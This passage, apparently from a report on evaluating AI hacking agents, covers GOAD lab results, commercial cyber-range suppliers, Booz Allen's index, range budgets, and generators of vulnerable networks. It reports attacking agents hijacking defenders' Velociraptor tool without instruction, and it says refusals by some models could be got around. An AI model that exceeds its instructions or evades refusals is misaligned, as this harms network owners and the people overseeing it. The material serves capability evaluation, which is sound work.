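Researchers who want a whole network often use Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free training lab from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It has five Windows servers in three domains and two forests. Its designers planted many weaknesses, including reused passwords, accounts with excessive permissions, badly configured certificates and a faulty trust between the forests. Scripts create some background activity to imitate a few employees at work. Besides the studies below, *PentestJudge* (2025), a paper on grading agents' behaviour, had its agents attack a private copy of GOAD.

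GOAD is free, but running it takes some work. According to Happe and Cito's (2026) replication report for an early GOAD study, the lab needs at least 48 GB of memory and about 190 GB of disk space, including the attacker's machine. Installation takes two to three hours. GOAD's makers cannot supply ready-made machines because the Windows evaluation licences last only 180 days. Microsoft had also withdrawn one component by the time Happe and Cito built their copy. They advise rebuilding the lab after every run because attacks leave it damaged. Rebuilding takes at least as long as a two-hour test run. Scripts such as those Palmer and Chen use reduce the manual work, and restoring a snapshot is faster than rebuilding.

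In an early study, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) assumed the attacker was already inside the network. They gave their agent, Cochise, a Kali Linux machine on the network and a list of possible usernames, but no login. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. In each of six two-hour runs, the agent took over between one and three accounts, at an average cost of $17.47 per account. About 36% of its commands were invalid, and it only began to move between hosts.

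The agent could already use some information that ordinary scanning programs ignore. For example, it read the files in a shared folder and always found a password in a script. Another file was a message between two employees that contained an odd word, possibly a password. The agent identified both names but did not match them to accounts on the network or try the word. The message is a small example of the scattered clues that Ghanem wanted.

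Three later studies used much newer models. Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 on GOAD as well as on the practice machines. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) rewrote their agent as a 630-line harness and ran it five times with each of two models. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) tested nine models three times each in his own, much larger harness, which had a valid employee login from the start.

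| Study | Models | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito, first study | o1 with GPT-4o | Accounts taken in two hours | 1 to 3 per run |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2; Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosts taken, out of 5 | 4 with each model |
| Happe and Cito, second study | Gemini 3 Flash; Claude Opus 4.7 | Domains taken, out of 3 | All 3 in 3 of 5 runs with each model |
| dos Santos | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra | Kinds of attack covered, out of 14 | 96–100% |

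Agents clearly improved on this lab between 2025 and 2026, but the table doesn't reliably show by how much, because each study counted something different. Comparing results on the same measure can also mislead. Happe and Cito's second study reports an average cost per account of $0.11 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.74 with Claude Opus 4.7, down from $17.47. The cost fell partly because the later agents took over whole domains, which gave them every account in each domain at once.

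Results differ even for the same agent and model. Deng and colleagues found that Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash took two of GOAD's five hosts in the best of three attempts. In Happe and Cito's own test, the same combination took all three domains in three of five runs. Each domain has its own controller, so those runs took at least three hosts. Deng and colleagues used an earlier version of Cochise, which may explain the difference. GOAD also changes as its makers add weaknesses, so two groups may be attacking different networks under the same name. Anyone publishing a GOAD result should give the exact version used, as Happe and Cito did for their first study.

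GOAD does test skills that single challenges miss. When Deng and colleagues gave a basic agent better tools, its score on a set of web challenges rose from 54% to 68%, but the number of GOAD hosts it compromised stayed at two. Better planning and a separate memory for things like passwords raised that number to four. On a network, the agent's main problem was keeping track of what it had found and deciding what to try next.

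Newer models leave little room for improvement on GOAD, however. Happe and Cito say so themselves, and compare the lab to a small company's badly maintained network, with no internal barriers between hosts. In dos Santos's tests, all nine models scored at least 96%, so the scores cannot show which model is the most capable. His results need more caution because he was testing his own tool, which has 22 specialised agents for attacking Active Directory and covers much the same weaknesses that GOAD's designers planted. Without the harness, coverage fell to between 21% and 54%, but that comparison included only three of the nine models.

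GOAD's solutions are as public as those of the practice machines, and one of its makers has published a walkthrough. Happe and Cito looked for signs that their agent had already learned these solutions, such as using a well-known GOAD password before finding it on the network, and found none. This check could reveal an agent skipping a step, but not one using prior knowledge to choose which weakness to look for first. Happe and Cito have since published complete logs of their runs so that others can study them without building the lab. A model trained after 2025 may therefore have both the walkthrough and these logs in its training data.

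### What a success or a failure on this material means

A typical practice machine offers only a few services to attack. GOAD offers more choices and has several routes to each domain, but it has so many weaknesses close together that an agent can make repeated mistakes and still find something that works. The agent in Happe and Cito's first study usually finished its two hours with about six promising leads it had not followed up.

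Success on GOAD or a retired machine is therefore weak evidence that an agent could break into a company. Failure is more informative, provided that the harness works and the budget is generous. An agent that cannot take over a domain on a flat network full of known weaknesses, with the solution possibly in its training data, is unlikely to succeed on a hardened network that nobody has written about. This makes GOAD and retired machines a good first test for small or older models, and a cheap way to find harness faults before paying for a better range.

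Evaluators could also rename everything in GOAD, remove most of its weaknesses, put firewalls between its domains and keep the modified version private. Renaming matters because GOAD takes its names from *Game of Thrones*, and these can help an agent more than an ordinary company's usernames would. The agent in the first study noticed the theme and began guessing passwords from the characters' titles and sayings.

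## Buying a range and what one costs

An evaluator who cannot spare the staff to build a network can pay a company for one. Companies in this market sell networks to attack, assessments of particular models, and protection against AI attackers. Some sell more than one of these, which matters because alarming test results bring in customers for protection.

### Companies that supply the network

SpecterOps, the US security company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, also offers ranges to other evaluators. Its sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, lists dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones, and managed hosting for many copies at once. The attack routes come from attacks that the company's consultants have carried out on clients' networks. Each scenario has a known way to the objective, so the standard product is closer to AISI's earlier ranges than to Zero Energy.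 The page describes current models as struggling with long attack chains, but the best ones no longer do. It also offers comparisons with human completion rates, but doesn't give the number of people who attempted each scenario, the scoring method or any prices.

Hack The Box launched its AI Range in December 2025 for companies, security providers and governments. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), it has thousands of targets that change over time. A buyer would need to know how many of them belong to one connected network, because attacking separate machines doesn't test whether an agent can move through a network. The launch announcement cites a capture-the-flag contest from April 2025 in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but did far worse than people on the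 last multi-step ones. Because of the contest's format and its now-old models, it is weak evidence of how a current agent would do on the range. Hack The Box also earns money from training people, and BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents* mentions plans for a certificate in testing AI systems.

Cloud Range's AI Validation Range is mainly for security teams that want to know which of their own tasks they can hand to AI, and the AI under test is usually the defender. According to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders*, the company supplies simulated office networks with licensed security tools, complex traffic and a library of automated attacks. An evaluator could perhaps use the same network to test an attacking agent, but would have to set up the starting position, the objective and the scoring separately. In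 its published five-step framework, Cloud Range tells customers to measure accuracy, consistency and risk, but gives no rule for scoring any of them.

### Experiments on the CYBER RANGES platform

CYBER RANGES, a supplier in Cyprus, provides networks for military and government exercises, and researchers have published tests of AI attackers on two of them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had agents imitate five hacking groups linked to governments, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. They wanted to know whether investigators could still identify such groups by their methods if anyone could tell an AI to copy them. Every attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and other AI agents defended the networks.

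The study had 20 experiments, which works out to one for each combination of five groups, two defending models and two networks. The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and prepare in other ways. Then the attacker started, and both worked until about six hours had passed. The attacker won if it gained control of the domain or spread to at least three hosts. Attackers won all ten experiments on the enterprise network, taking between 2 and 12 hosts, and none of the ten on the military network.

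In eight of the ten wins, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing hosts, and sent commands through it, though nobody had told them to. An evaluator can only discover this kind of behaviour on a range with working defensive software.

The military result is harder to interpret. Balassone and colleagues report that in earlier work an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take the whole military network, compared with 4 hours for the enterprise one. In five and a half hours, an attacker might therefore have made little progress even without a defender. The researchers argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. That may be true, but without undefended runs of the same length, it is unclear how much of the result was due to the defenders and how much to the network's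 layout. The group's earlier study did make such a comparison and found that AI defenders reduced the attackers' success by 0 to 55%.

One of the paper's authors works for CYBER RANGES. Several others work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attacking agent's software and one of the two defending models. Both companies benefit if the networks look realistic and the agents look capable. But the paper describes its procedure and how it defines a win, so readers can notice problems such as the lack of runs without a defender.

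### Assessments and the Booz Allen index

Irregular sells the second kind of product, an assessment of a developer's model. For GPT-6 Astra, it used FrontierCyber and two other sets of tests. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from failures, and the Atomic suite has 22 narrower challenges. Irregular has published success rates for each, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. A company that sells these assessments needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and presumably wants the developer to hire it again.

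Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, assesses models without working for their developers, but it sells protection too. In September 2026, it ranked 18 American and Chinese models in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Each model controlled an attacker machine without a menu of tools or a harness to guide it. The company's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores out of 100:

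- The kill chain score measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an intrusion on an Active Directory network, from reconnaissance to control of the domain. Models attempt it with and without a stolen login.
- The vulnerability research score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. One program has a planted flaw, and the other has a real one that nobody had reported.

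Only the kill chain score comes from a range, and the ranking can hide it, as six of the top seven models show.

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the domain | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the domain | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the domain | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
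| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the domain | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |

Muse Spark and Kimi K3 have the same index, although Muse Spark got much further into the network. Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher kill chain score than GLM-5.2 but never got as far. This could happen if Opus reached the middle stages reliably and GLM-5.2 reached the end only once or twice. Readers cannot check this because the report omits the points for each stage, the number of attempts, the token budget and the number of hosts. It also calls the network "defended" without saying whether the defences blocked anything.

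Booz Allen (2026) extended the index to 30 models in an update published on 28 October. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, gained full control of the network in every attempt in both conditions. But the highest kill chain score for an American model is 86, so a model can apparently succeed every time and still lose 14 points. Booz Allen also acknowledges that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where it lacked special access from their makers. The two models' rankings therefore partly reflect what access the companies had agreed to give, and a criminal who found a way around the refusals might get much further with the same models.

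Another finding in the September report weakens its own ranking. When Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet a harness, the model "rivaled" Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th with an index of 13. The result suggests that the ranking measures how well a model works without help, and few serious attackers would use one that way. But Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to Mythos. The Next Web also points out that the report says all nine leading models tested scored zero on the real software flaw, but then says that Anthropic's models found it.

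Booz Allen announced the index in the same press release as a new product, Vellox Labs Guile. According to ExecutiveBiz, a business news site, Guile plants false signals on a network to lead AI attackers away from important systems. The report claims that coordinated methods of this kind reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in the company's tests, but it doesn't give the models, networks or number of runs used. It also recommends binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure and a national programme for testing models. Booz Allen could bid for much of the resulting work. None of this makes the kill chain results wrong, and the company did at least take them from network and host logs instead of trusting the models' own accounts, but only the company's own claim supports the 95% figure.

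| Company | What it sells | Main claim | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps | Hosted networks and advice on results | Large ranges show limits that CTFs miss | None on its sales page |
| Hack The Box | Hosted targets and training | AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges | Contest totals only |
| Cloud Range | Hosted networks for security teams | Customers can find out whether an AI is ready for work | Five steps, no scoring rule |
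| CYBER RANGES | Networks for exercises | AI attackers won on one network and failed on another | Procedure and definition of a win, in a research paper |
| Irregular | Assessments of models | GPT-6 Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol | Description of the tests and success rates |
| Booz Allen | Protection against AI attackers, alongside its index | Only Claude Mythos completes an intrusion reliably; false signals stop 95% of attacks | Formula and stages for the index; nothing for the 95% |

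### What a buyer should ask for

Access to the logs is the most useful thing for a buyer to get in writing. A supplier's statement that an agent reached stage five is hard to use if the buyer cannot see how. Booz Allen's list of evidence is a good model for a contract: network traffic, logs from each host, the domain controller's records, alerts from detection sensors and the full transcript of the agent's commands. The buyer should receive the raw files and be free to publish findings from them, including criticism of the range.

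The supplier should also guarantee resets, stating how long it takes to restore a copy, how it checks that every copy is identical, and who pays when a run fails for technical reasons. Failed runs are a real expense with slow models. AISI had to stop one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy early because of infrastructure problems, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, and the median successful run with that model took 42.6 hours. The contract should also settle who is responsible for configuration mistakes, which even AISI and its expert partners made.

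Exclusivity is probably the hardest point to negotiate. SpecterOps says both AI developers and government evaluators use its ranges. A ready-made scenario is cheaper because several customers share its cost, but a developer could practise on it, or even train a model on logs from its own runs, before a government tests that model on the same network. A buyer who can't afford an exclusive range can still ask who else has used the scenario and since when, and whether the supplier will change the attack route before the test.

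Someone other than the supplier and the model's developer should decide whether a run succeeded. Booz Allen checked the models' claims against its own logs and names no outside party, though it describes its results as "independently verified". When the objective is a specific file or password, independent scoring takes little work, because the outside scorer can hold the correct answer and compare it with what the agent submits. The scorer must still read some of the logs to check whether the agent reached the answer legitimately.

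### Where the money goes

SpecterOps, Hack The Box and Cloud Range advertise their ranges without prices, so buyers have to ask for quotes. Buyers can judge those quotes better if they estimate what it would cost to build the same range. AISI has published some of the figures needed for this estimate.

The main cost is staff time. Zero Energy took five months, which Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* says included designing, building and securing it. The number of people who worked on it is not public. Model usage was cheap by comparison. At public prices, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range 12 times at a median of $168, and GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times at a median of $429. Multiplying each median by the number of solves gives a total of about $6,700. Even one person working on the range for five months, at an assumed $15,000 a month including overheads, would have cost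 $75,000, or 11 times as much. The $6,700 leaves out the failed runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, but those would have had to cost more than $68,000 for model usage to match labour.

The cost of a run also varies widely around the median. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A run stops once the agent solves the range, but an agent that keeps trying without success can use its whole token budget. A weak model can therefore cost more per run than a strong one at the same price per token.

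Prices per token differ even more. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their costs here are based on their makers' advertised prices.

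### A budget for 20 hosts and 50 runs

Suppose an evaluator builds a range with 20 hosts and tests five models on it ten times each. The prices below are assumptions, except for the $168 per run, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

Each copy needs the 20 hosts, an attacker machine and a monitoring server. With 8 GB of memory and two virtual processors per machine, a copy uses 176 GB and 44 virtual processors. The memory per machine matches GOAD, which needs 48 GB for six machines. A cloud provider charges $4 an hour for one copy, including storage. A run takes 20 hours, and restoring and checking the copy takes another 4.

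With one copy of the range for each model, the 50 runs take ten days and need 880 GB of memory and 220 virtual processors at once. With a single copy, they take 50 days. The hosting cost is the same either way because the provider charges by the hour. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra would need its copy for more than 19 days.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Design labour | Three people for five months at $15,000 a month each | $225,000 |
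| Licences | Windows, endpoint protection and monitoring for a year | $10,000 |
| Hosting during design | One copy running for five months (3,650 hours) | $14,600 |
| Validation by experts | 120 hours at $150 | $18,000 |
| Upkeep | Three days a month for a year at $750 a day | $27,000 |
| Hosting during runs | 50 runs of 24 hours at $4 an hour | $4,800 |
| Model usage | 50 runs at $168 | $8,400 |
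| Log review | Four hours per run at $100 an hour | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$327,800** |

Design labour makes up 69% of the total cost and model usage less than 3%. At GPT-6 Astra's $429 per run, model usage would rise to $21,450, or about 6% of a slightly larger total. Even if one person could do the whole design in five months, the labour would cost more than three times as much as model usage at that price.

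The 120 hours for validation include 20 hours for each of two experts to solve the range once, plus 80 hours between them to look for unintended routes. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to solve The Last Ones, a range of the same size. A harder network would take longer, especially one without a planted path.

Four hours of review per run is enough to follow the main events of a 20-hour attack, but not to read everything. Reviewers have less to read than the token count would suggest, since they have to read the agent's history only once. AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts that need close attention.

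Upkeep is easy to leave out of a budget. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, but the range's patches dated from before September 2026. Keeping a hardened network current takes regular work, and each round of patches may close a route that earlier models used. The budget also omits the secure platform the range runs on, which an evaluator with existing facilities would already have.

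Buying hardware makes sense only for heavy use. A server with 1,024 GB of memory can hold all five copies. If it costs $40,000, the same money would run one copy in the cloud for 10,000 hours, enough for more than 400 runs. The server's electricity and maintenance would be extra.

### More models and more repeats

The first five items in the budget cost $294,600 regardless of the number of runs. Each run adds $664, made up of $168 for the model, $96 for hosting and $400 for review. The table shows how the cost of running the tests grows while design labour stays at $225,000.

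| Models and repeats | Runs | Model usage at $168 | Model usage at $429 | Log review | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 10 runs each | 50 | $8,400 | $21,450 | $20,000 | $4,800 |
| 20 models, 10 runs each | 200 | $33,600 | $85,800 | $80,000 | $19,200 |
| 20 models, 30 runs each | 600 | $100,800 | $257,400 | $240,000 | $57,600 |

The total cost of model usage exceeds that of design labour after about 525 runs at $429 per run, or about 1,340 runs at $168 per run. The total cost of log review exceeds that of design labour after about 563 runs. With cheap models, human log review costs far more than model usage. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices, even hosting would cost about 80 times as much as the model.

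A real evaluation can take the low hundreds of runs. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one. At $664 each, those runs would have cost about $81,000, still much less than the fixed cost of one range in this example.

Larger token budgets would make model usage a bigger share of the cost. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per run, found that its performance was still improving at that limit and expected further improvement with more tokens. Evaluators can save money by stopping early. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation where the estimates are already precise enough and continues it elsewhere. In this example, cutting from ten runs to five would save $3,320 per model, which is trivial for five models but adds up over a large programme.

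The fixed cost is also why suppliers sell the same scenario more than once. Five customers who shared it equally would pay about $59,000 each before the supplier's profit. A buyer who insists on exclusivity has to cover all of it, and the range may not stay difficult for long. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did the first time it tested them.

A range that the leading models have solved still has some value for testing weaker ones. In its mid-2026 tests, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. Zero Energy will probably remain a difficult test for open-weight models into 2027, and AISI has already paid for the design.

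## Generating vulnerable networks automatically

Five months of work on Zero Energy produced a single network for AISI. AISI can test any number of models on it, but can't tell from the results how they would do on a different network. With a program that generates networks, evaluators can find out by running the same agent on dozens or hundreds of them.

Generators can also replace a network once its solution becomes known. University teachers have a similar problem when students share solutions. *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (2022) mentions three cases in a Birmingham security course where groups of students copied flags or shared a virtual machine. The paper's remedy is to give every student a machine with personalised content.

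Generators also make it easier to vary difficulty one factor at a time. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same three-step attacks into networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The strongest agent tested, Kimi K3, completed 60.8% of the attacks in the smallest networks and 50.2% in the largest, where it typically needed 70% more tool calls.

### Scripts, random machines and specifications

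The simplest tools rebuild a fixed design. Ludus, which Palmer and Chen used for GOAD, uses Packer to prepare template machines and Ansible to install and configure the software on each copy. For the cloud service that collects the monitoring data, Palmer and Chen suggest Terraform, which creates cloud resources from a written description. These scripts produce the same network every time, and editing the names and passwords before a rebuild leaves the weaknesses unchanged.

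SecGen randomly picks each machine's operating system, services, accounts and weaknesses to fit constraints that an instructor writes in a file. For example, the instructor can require that a remote attacker be able to gain an ordinary user's rights. SecGen can also vary password strength. Universities have taught with it, and a national security competition in the UK has used it. ALPACA, which *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) describes, uses planning software to arrange weaknesses in a sequence, but only on one virtual machine.

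Other tools, such as the open-source program CyRIS and the KYPO range platform, build a whole exercise from a specification, a file in which the designer lists the machines and connections. Skandylas and Asplund (2026) point out in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* that each specification yields only one scenario, so a hundred networks need a hundred specifications. A correct specification may also describe a network that nobody can break into. The language in *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (2020) lets software validate a design before building it, but its developers left the guarantee of at least one attack route for future work.

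### Guaranteeing a route

An attack graph shows the positions an attacker could hold in a network, with an arrow wherever an attack leads from one to another. If a path of arrows connects the start to the objective, the network is solvable in theory. *URSID* (2023) starts with an attack scenario in this form and refines it into a network on which the attack should work. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training agents, instead places services on hosts at random and then applies checks that ensure a solution exists.

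Skandylas and Asplund's generator builds the network in an order that guarantees the attacker a route through it. The generator first uses a logic program to list every layout that satisfies the designer's rules. It then places locks between parts of the network, which the attacker can pass only with the right key, such as a password. The locks divide the network into regions, and the generator picks one as the attacker's starting region. It hides the key to a neighbouring lock somewhere in that region, adds whatever lies behind the lock to the region, and repeats the process. No key can end up behind its own lock, because the generator only hides keys in places the attacker can already reach.

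This guarantee holds fully only in a simulator. Skandylas and Asplund acknowledge that on virtual machines, every weakness also needs a working exploit, and exploits must not crash a host or break a connection the attacker still needs. They report no attacks on deployed networks, so it is unclear how often these conditions fail.

### Language models as designers

Language models can write the specification too. *ARCeR* (2025) turns a plain-language request into configuration files for several range platforms. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), a model generates networks for a simulator, and software discards any that fail checks, such as those with inconsistent firewall rules.

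Without help, models often write networks that don't run. In *AgentCyTE*, Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025) found that only 38.3% of the networks their models wrote would run in CORE, a network emulator, despite extensive work on the prompts. In a separate test with one attempt per network, three models succeeded 17% to 28% of the time. Showing a model its errors did not solve the problem, because it kept making the same correction. The researchers therefore added an agent that lists several possible causes of a failure and tries a different repair for each.

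Three of the same researchers later built ScenarioForge (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026), which leaves less to the model. The model proposes a network, and ordinary software then looks for a tested component to match each part of the proposal, reporting a failure if it finds none. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 requests without this system, only four of the resulting networks loaded properly in CORE. Most of the others loaded with no machines in them. Giving the model an example file raised the number to 28, so much of the difficulty was with the file format. Further guidance raised it to 41. With ScenarioForge, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, a much smaller open-weight model, produced networks that loaded properly for all 50 requests.

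### RangeFactory's method, step by step

RangeFactory also uses language-model agents, all running on DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it tests every finished network by attacking it.

1. *Study each weakness separately.* RangeFactory started with 257 vulnerable programs from two public collections. One agent attacks each program, and another tests what the resulting access allows, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to other machines. The 239 programs that the agents attacked successfully go into a library, along with what each attack requires and yields.
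2. *Choose a topology and place the objective.* A template describes three zones, for example a public-facing zone, an application zone and a data zone. Each has an empty slot for one weakness, and the final objective is in the last zone.
3. *Build the route.* For the outer slot, the software picks a weakness that an outsider can exploit. It then looks for a second weakness whose requirements the first one meets, and so on inwards. For example, an attack that requires running commands on the previous host cannot follow one that only allows reading files. If nothing fits, the software goes back and changes an earlier choice. It examined 23,789 combinations and kept 1,840.
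4. *Add decoys.* These are ordinary business services in varying numbers, none of them on the route.
5. *Deploy.* RangeFactory starts the network in Linux containers and checks that the hosts, services and connections work.
6. *Verify.* An agent with instructions for each exploit has an hour to complete the whole attack, while a separate program checks for a hidden objective on each of the three vulnerable hosts. If the agent made a mistake, it gets another attempt. If two weaknesses turn out not to work together, the system rejects the network and avoids that combination in future.

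Of the 1,840 networks, 1,148 (62.4%) passed. Deploying a network and attacking it for the first time took 16 minutes on average.

### Counting the networks in a small example

The matching in step 3 can also start from the objective and work backwards, which is easier to follow by hand. Suppose the designers of the pump firm's range want many variants of it and have a library of seven invented weaknesses. The objective is still to read the drawings on the design server.

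| Weakness in | Zone | Requires a connection from | Lets the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering portal | Outer | The internet | Run commands |
| Upload page | Outer | The internet | Run commands |
| Download page | Outer | The internet | Read files |
| File-sharing service | Office | The outer zone | Run commands |
| Staff wiki | Office | The outer zone | Run commands |
| Drawings database | Research | The office zone | Read files |
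| Maintenance service | Research | The office zone | Run commands |

Either research weakness is enough to read the drawings, since an attacker who can run commands can also read files. Both research weaknesses require a connection from the office zone, so the attacker must be able to run commands on an office host and relay traffic through it. Both office weaknesses allow this, but they require the attacker to run commands in the outer zone, which rules out the download page. That leaves two usable weaknesses in each of the three zones, or 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. A generator that ignored the requirements would have produced 12 routes, four of them impossible.

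The designers also add two of four possible decoy hosts, which gives six pairs, and one of ten sets of employee names and passwords. The generator can now produce 8 × 6 × 10 = 480 distinct networks. But each of the eight routes appears in 60 of them, and together the routes use only six weaknesses. Every route also requires the attacker to take a host in one zone and relay through it to the next, so an agent that can't set up a relay would solve none of the networks. An agent that can set up relays and exploit all six weaknesses would probably solve nearly all of them.

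The published generators produce near-duplicates in the same way. RangeFactory's 1,148 networks contain only 287 different routes, each placed in four networks of different sizes, and every route is a straight line of three steps. Jiang and colleagues therefore base their statistics on the 287 routes, which gives each model's score a margin of error of ±8 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, even the difference between the top two models, which scored 55.7% and 41.2%, could be due to chance.

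Skandylas and Asplund count 15,552 possible networks with five subsystems (small groups of hosts) and 11.5 million with twelve. Dividing by the number of layouts gives exactly 576 networks per layout in both cases, so the growth comes entirely from more ways to connect the subsystems, not from more variety inside them.

New combinations of flaws also only partly protect against memorised solutions when the flaws themselves are public. Kimi K3 completed 20.1% of RangeFactory's attacks when given a map of the network. It completed 55.7% when Jiang and colleagues also told it which services and known flaws the targets had and gave it any logins it needed. They acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from the model's familiarity with those flaws.

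### How often generated networks work

A generated network can run correctly and still have no working attack route. Jiang and colleagues showed this by combining weaknesses in four ways and testing 200 networks made each way.

| How the generator chose weaknesses | Network ran properly | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By their published descriptions | 91.0% | 13.5% |
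| By what each attack requires and yields | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| As above, plus practical needs seen in earlier attacks | 95.0% | 60.0% |

A reported success rate therefore means little unless readers know which of these checks it refers to. Acosta and colleagues report that all 226 of their prepared scenarios passed, but their check is closer to the one in the middle column. Their software confirms that the services, files and firewall rules are in place, and it solves some steps automatically. It does not exploit the vulnerable hosts, which account for more than half of the steps. The scenarios also used only components that had already passed checks. Of the 100 networks that the two models designed with ScenarioForge, 93 worked the first time the researchers started them. The other seven worked after a rerun or after components were replaced.

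Testing by attack may also reject networks that are solvable but too hard for the generator's own agent. Kimi K3 solved 12 of 150 networks on which DeepSeek V4-Pro had failed. Evaluators may need these harder networks to compare the strongest models. A successful attack also doesn't rule out a shorter, unintended route, and experts cannot search a thousand networks for one by hand, as they might search a single network.

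RangeFactory and ScenarioForge build their targets from containers, so neither replaces a range like GOAD or Zero Energy. Jiang and colleagues state that their networks do not cover Windows domains.

### Whether a generator can leave coherent clues

Ghanem doubted that a range assembled from a stock of attack methods could have the connected clues of a hand-built one. RangeFactory mostly supports his view. In its networks, an attacker who takes one host gains a position to attack the next, and the decoys contain nothing useful. Skandylas and Asplund's keys do connect different parts of the network, but their generator hides them at random, whereas the login on the pump firm's web server was there for an ordinary reason. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the broader point that generated ranges may be "structurally correct but substantively limited".

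ScenarioForge is the best counterexample so far. It includes 85 small programs that create chat exports, support tickets, notes and other items, and later steps can depend on their contents. In one scenario, the attacker gets a file from a service on one host and submits it to a program on another, which returns the address of a third. Another scenario combines clues from a bounced email, a mailbox message and an email security report. A generator can therefore spread information across a network and check that the pieces fit together. But its scenarios are still closer to CTF puzzles than to Ghanem's PDF, because each item belongs to a step with its own expected answer, which gives the agent an obvious reason to examine it. By contrast, the employee's name on the pump firm's help page had no apparent use until the attacker reached the maintenance workstation.

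A generator might create clues of that kind using the method in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which was designed for office assistants. The method takes a company's industry, size, business model and list of software, and generates a shared record of the people and things in the company. All the company's simulated applications draw on this record, which should keep their contents consistent. Across 23 generated companies, the average realism score rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the share of records that checks flagged as artificial fell from 55.2% to zero. The scores do not measure how closely each generated company resembles a matching real one, and the benchmark involves no attacks.

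A range generator could likewise create the employees, their jobs and their accounts first, then write documents that each reveal a little about them. Most would be useless to an attacker, but a few would matter much later in the intrusion. Neither RangeFactory nor ScenarioForge works this way, and neither study compares how agents perform on generated and hand-built networks with equally long attack routes. If agents did well on the generated networks but got stuck on the hand-built ones after overlooking a document, that would be good evidence for Ghanem's objection.

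## Simulating users, background traffic and everyday activity

In the pump firm's network, the attacker reached the drawings through a session that an employee had open on the maintenance workstation. A newly built copy of that network has no such session, because nobody works there. It has unused accounts, empty mailboxes and folders where every file has the same date. Part of the attacker's route is missing unless the designers also simulate the employees' activity.

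Many ranges do little to simulate users or background traffic. Zero Energy had no real users, and *PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review in which only about 8% of the ranges surveyed made realistic traffic a priority.

### What an empty network lacks

When someone logs in to a Windows machine, it usually stores credentials that let the person use other services without retyping the password. An attacker with administrator rights on that machine can often reuse them. A support technician who logs in to 20 machines a day may leave credentials on all of them. An unused network can therefore be harder to break into than a busy one with the same settings.

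Other kinds of activity can help or hinder an attacker.

| Everyday activity | How it can help an attacker | How it can hinder an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions and cached credentials | They give access to more hosts | They stop working when people log off or change passwords |
| Email and old documents | They reveal names, passwords and the network's layout | They take many tokens to read, and much of the content is out of date |
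| Changing files | They show which people and machines are active | They make the attacker's earlier findings wrong |
| Employees at work | An attacker can trick them into opening a file | They switch machines off or report something odd |
| Normal traffic | It may contain logins to capture, and it hides the attack | It makes useful connections harder to pick out |
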